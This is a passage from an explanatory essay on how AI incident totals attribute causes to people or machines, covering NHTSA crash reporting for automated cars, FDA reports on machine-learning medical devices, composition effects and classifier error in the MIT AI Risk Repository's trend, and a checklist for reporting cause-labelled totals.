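Drivers make many mistakes, and a different rule would probably still find a driver's error in most crashes. But the 94% figure doesn't measure how many crashes a better road or car would have prevented, and its margin of 2.2 points covers only the uncertainty from sampling crashes. A rule that counted every but-for cause could produce a much higher figure for vehicles and roads without changing the figure for drivers.

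### Crash reports for automated cars

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required companies to report certain crashes of cars with automation. The order separates automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, from Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a driver supervises. The current rules come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

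| | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| System in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end | Required | Required |
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report | Report |
| Vehicle towed away | Report | No report on this ground |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report | No report on this ground |

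A car at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds. A driver could switch off a Level 2 system, drive by hand for 25 seconds and run a red light, and the crash would count if it met one of the other criteria. A crash shortly after a driver tried to switch the system on and it did not engage would count in the same way. A crash in which another car hits a driverless taxi from behind at a traffic light also counts. The company must report a crash even if it disputes the facts, and an allegation that its car contributed to someone else's collision is enough for that collision to count.

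These rules are sensible for a regulator looking for defects. If the order covered only systems that were on at the moment of impact, it could miss crashes in which the system disengaged just beforehand. In Tempe, Uber's software disengaged 0.02 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. But the rules also cover many crashes that the automation had nothing to do with, so the totals measure how often reportable crashes happened during or shortly after the use of automation.

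Crash counts can't be used to rank manufacturers either. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost at once, while others learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Suppose one company has 100 reportable crashes and hears about 90, and another has 200 and hears about 60. The first will report 50% more crashes despite having half as many. The order doesn't collect the number of cars or miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data alone. A crash can also appear more than once when companies have different information about it.

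Adding cause labels would also be difficult because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential: the automation version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the crash narrative. A coder needs the last two to distinguish a system that failed from one that someone used beyond its limits. Crash counts from before and after 16 June 2025 are also not directly comparable, because the amended order changed which crashes companies must report from that date.

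### Medical devices and their users

Reports on medical devices come closer to separating the machine's part from the person's. Between 2015 and October 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of 266 safety events with approved devices that use machine learning. The main problem was with the device in 248 events (93%) and with its use in 18 (7%). But use problems harmed a patient in 10 of 18 events (56%), compared with 33 of 248 (13%) for device problems.

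We can't safely conclude from these reports that machines are nearly always at fault, or that user error is four times as dangerous. One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 events, and many of its problems were mechanical, such as an arm that moved unexpectedly. Only 25 events were mainly due to an algorithm's wrong output, so "device" is a poor proxy for "AI". The difference in harm may partly reflect reporting, because manufacturers must report malfunctions that could injure someone, while a user's harmless mistake may never be noticed.

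Joint failures also have to be put in one of the two categories. Five people used a home heart monitor while having a heart attack, and it reported a normal rhythm. The manufacturer attributed these events to use error, because the monitor detects irregular rhythms and isn't meant to detect heart attacks. Under the labelling rules proposed earlier, these events would be recorded as the use of a device beyond its limits, with a note that it met its specification. The rules would also leave open whether a frightened customer could be expected to know the difference between an irregular rhythm and a heart attack.

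The FDA's own event type is even less informative. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 reported adverse events for 36 devices, of which 458 were "malfunctions". That label can include user error. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions, although many of the narratives attribute the problem to the user. In one, the user had put in expired test strips. A classifier trained on the official codes would learn to label such cases as machine failures.

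A use problem does not rule out the device as a cause either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that devices with use-related problems had a higher risk of recall. One possible reason is that hospitals were using them in settings that differed from the original ones. Manufacturers can anticipate and test for such differences.

### The tracker's rising human share

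According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the proportion of incidents attributed to people rather than AI rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Five yearly figures would fall into rising order by chance only once in 120 times, so the trend is probably not luck, though luck is more plausible if someone looked through many categories for a pattern. The repository's other figures suggest an explanation other than people becoming more careless with AI.

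Incidents of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also rose as a share of the total each year. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. Fraud and manipulation make up 329 of the 426 malicious incidents, and the most common purpose of the AI systems in the database is making deepfake videos. A scam usually has a human scammer, so more scams will tend to produce more "human" labels.

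The effect could be large. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of malicious incidents and 20% of all others "human", and that these rates stay fixed. If malicious incidents grow from 20% to 57% of the database, the share of all incidents labeled "human" rises from 28% to 43%. That rise would come entirely from the larger share of malicious incidents, so it couldn't be used to judge whether drivers, nurses and engineers are checking their machines less. The tracker's team could test for this effect by calculating the human share within each risk domain every year and then averaging those shares with one fixed mix of domains. If the rise disappears, fraud and other changes in the mix explain it.

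The cause label for deepfake scams is also unstable, because a coder could name either the scammer or the AI as the cause. In the AI Incident Database's copy of the labels, 193 of the 988 incidents are classed as fraud and manipulation. Switching the cause label on half of those 193 could change the share of incidents attributed to humans by up to 10 percentage points.

News selection may also contribute, since the AIID relies mostly on press reports. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares of coverage have grown while others have shrunk. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. If reports of unreliable systems went from 100 out of 200 to 150 out of 500, their share would drop from 50% to 30% even though there were more of them. The paper reports a falling share for lack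 of capability or robustness, a theme that mostly concerns the machine's own failures, and growth in other coverage could be the reason. Editors may also have lost interest in ordinary chatbot mistakes once these were no longer new.

A change of model is harder to rule out, because the tracker has used more than one version of Claude Sonnet. If the team labelled old incidents with one model and new ones with another, some of the trend could come from the switch. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's plan to relabel the whole database would fix that, but it would make the new figures hard to compare with those already cited. Running the old and new models on the same few hundred incidents would show how much the switch alone changes the total.

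Relabelling everything with one model still wouldn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the same model can make different mistakes on different years' incidents. In this invented example, the true AI share rises, but the later human incidents are mostly obvious scams that the classifier seldom mistakes for AI failures:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| True AI share | 60% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
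| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Observed AI share | 66% | 62% |
| Corrected with the 2022 error rates | 60% | 53% |
| Corrected with each year's own error rates | 60% | 65% |

The observed share falls although the true share rises, and correcting both years with the 2022 error rates makes the false trend steeper. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data. Language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and J was below 0.2 for one model's answers and at least 0.38 for the other's. One comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher, with an interval that excluded the correct value. A corrected trend therefore needs hand-labelled incidents from every year, or at least from the first and last years.

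MIT AI Risk Repository's *Timeline*, an earlier page from the tracker, listed both fraud and false or misleading information as rising clearly every year since 2022, but the tracker's newer list of findings mentions only fraud.

### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes a total based on cause labels should report:

1. What the label claims, including the stopping rule and the rule for joint failures.
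2. The share of joint failures, or the lowest and highest totals that the rules for them could produce.
3. The share of incidents with insufficient evidence.
4. How incidents get into the database, and whether anyone knows how many uses, miles or patients lie behind them.
5. The model, the version of the prompt and the date of labelling. After a change, add the results of both versions on the same incidents.
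6. How many incidents people labelled by hand, how they chose them, how well they agreed, and whether they had seen the model's answers.
7. Sensitivity and specificity for each cause, with separate figures for each year in a trend.
8. The raw total and the corrected one, with the method and an interval that includes the uncertainty from hand-labelling.
9. For trends, the number of incidents as well as the share, and the share with the mix of incidents held fixed.
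10. One sentence that people can quote without the rest of the document, such as "Machines contributed to 75% of the incidents in this database and people to 60%, including 35% in which both did."
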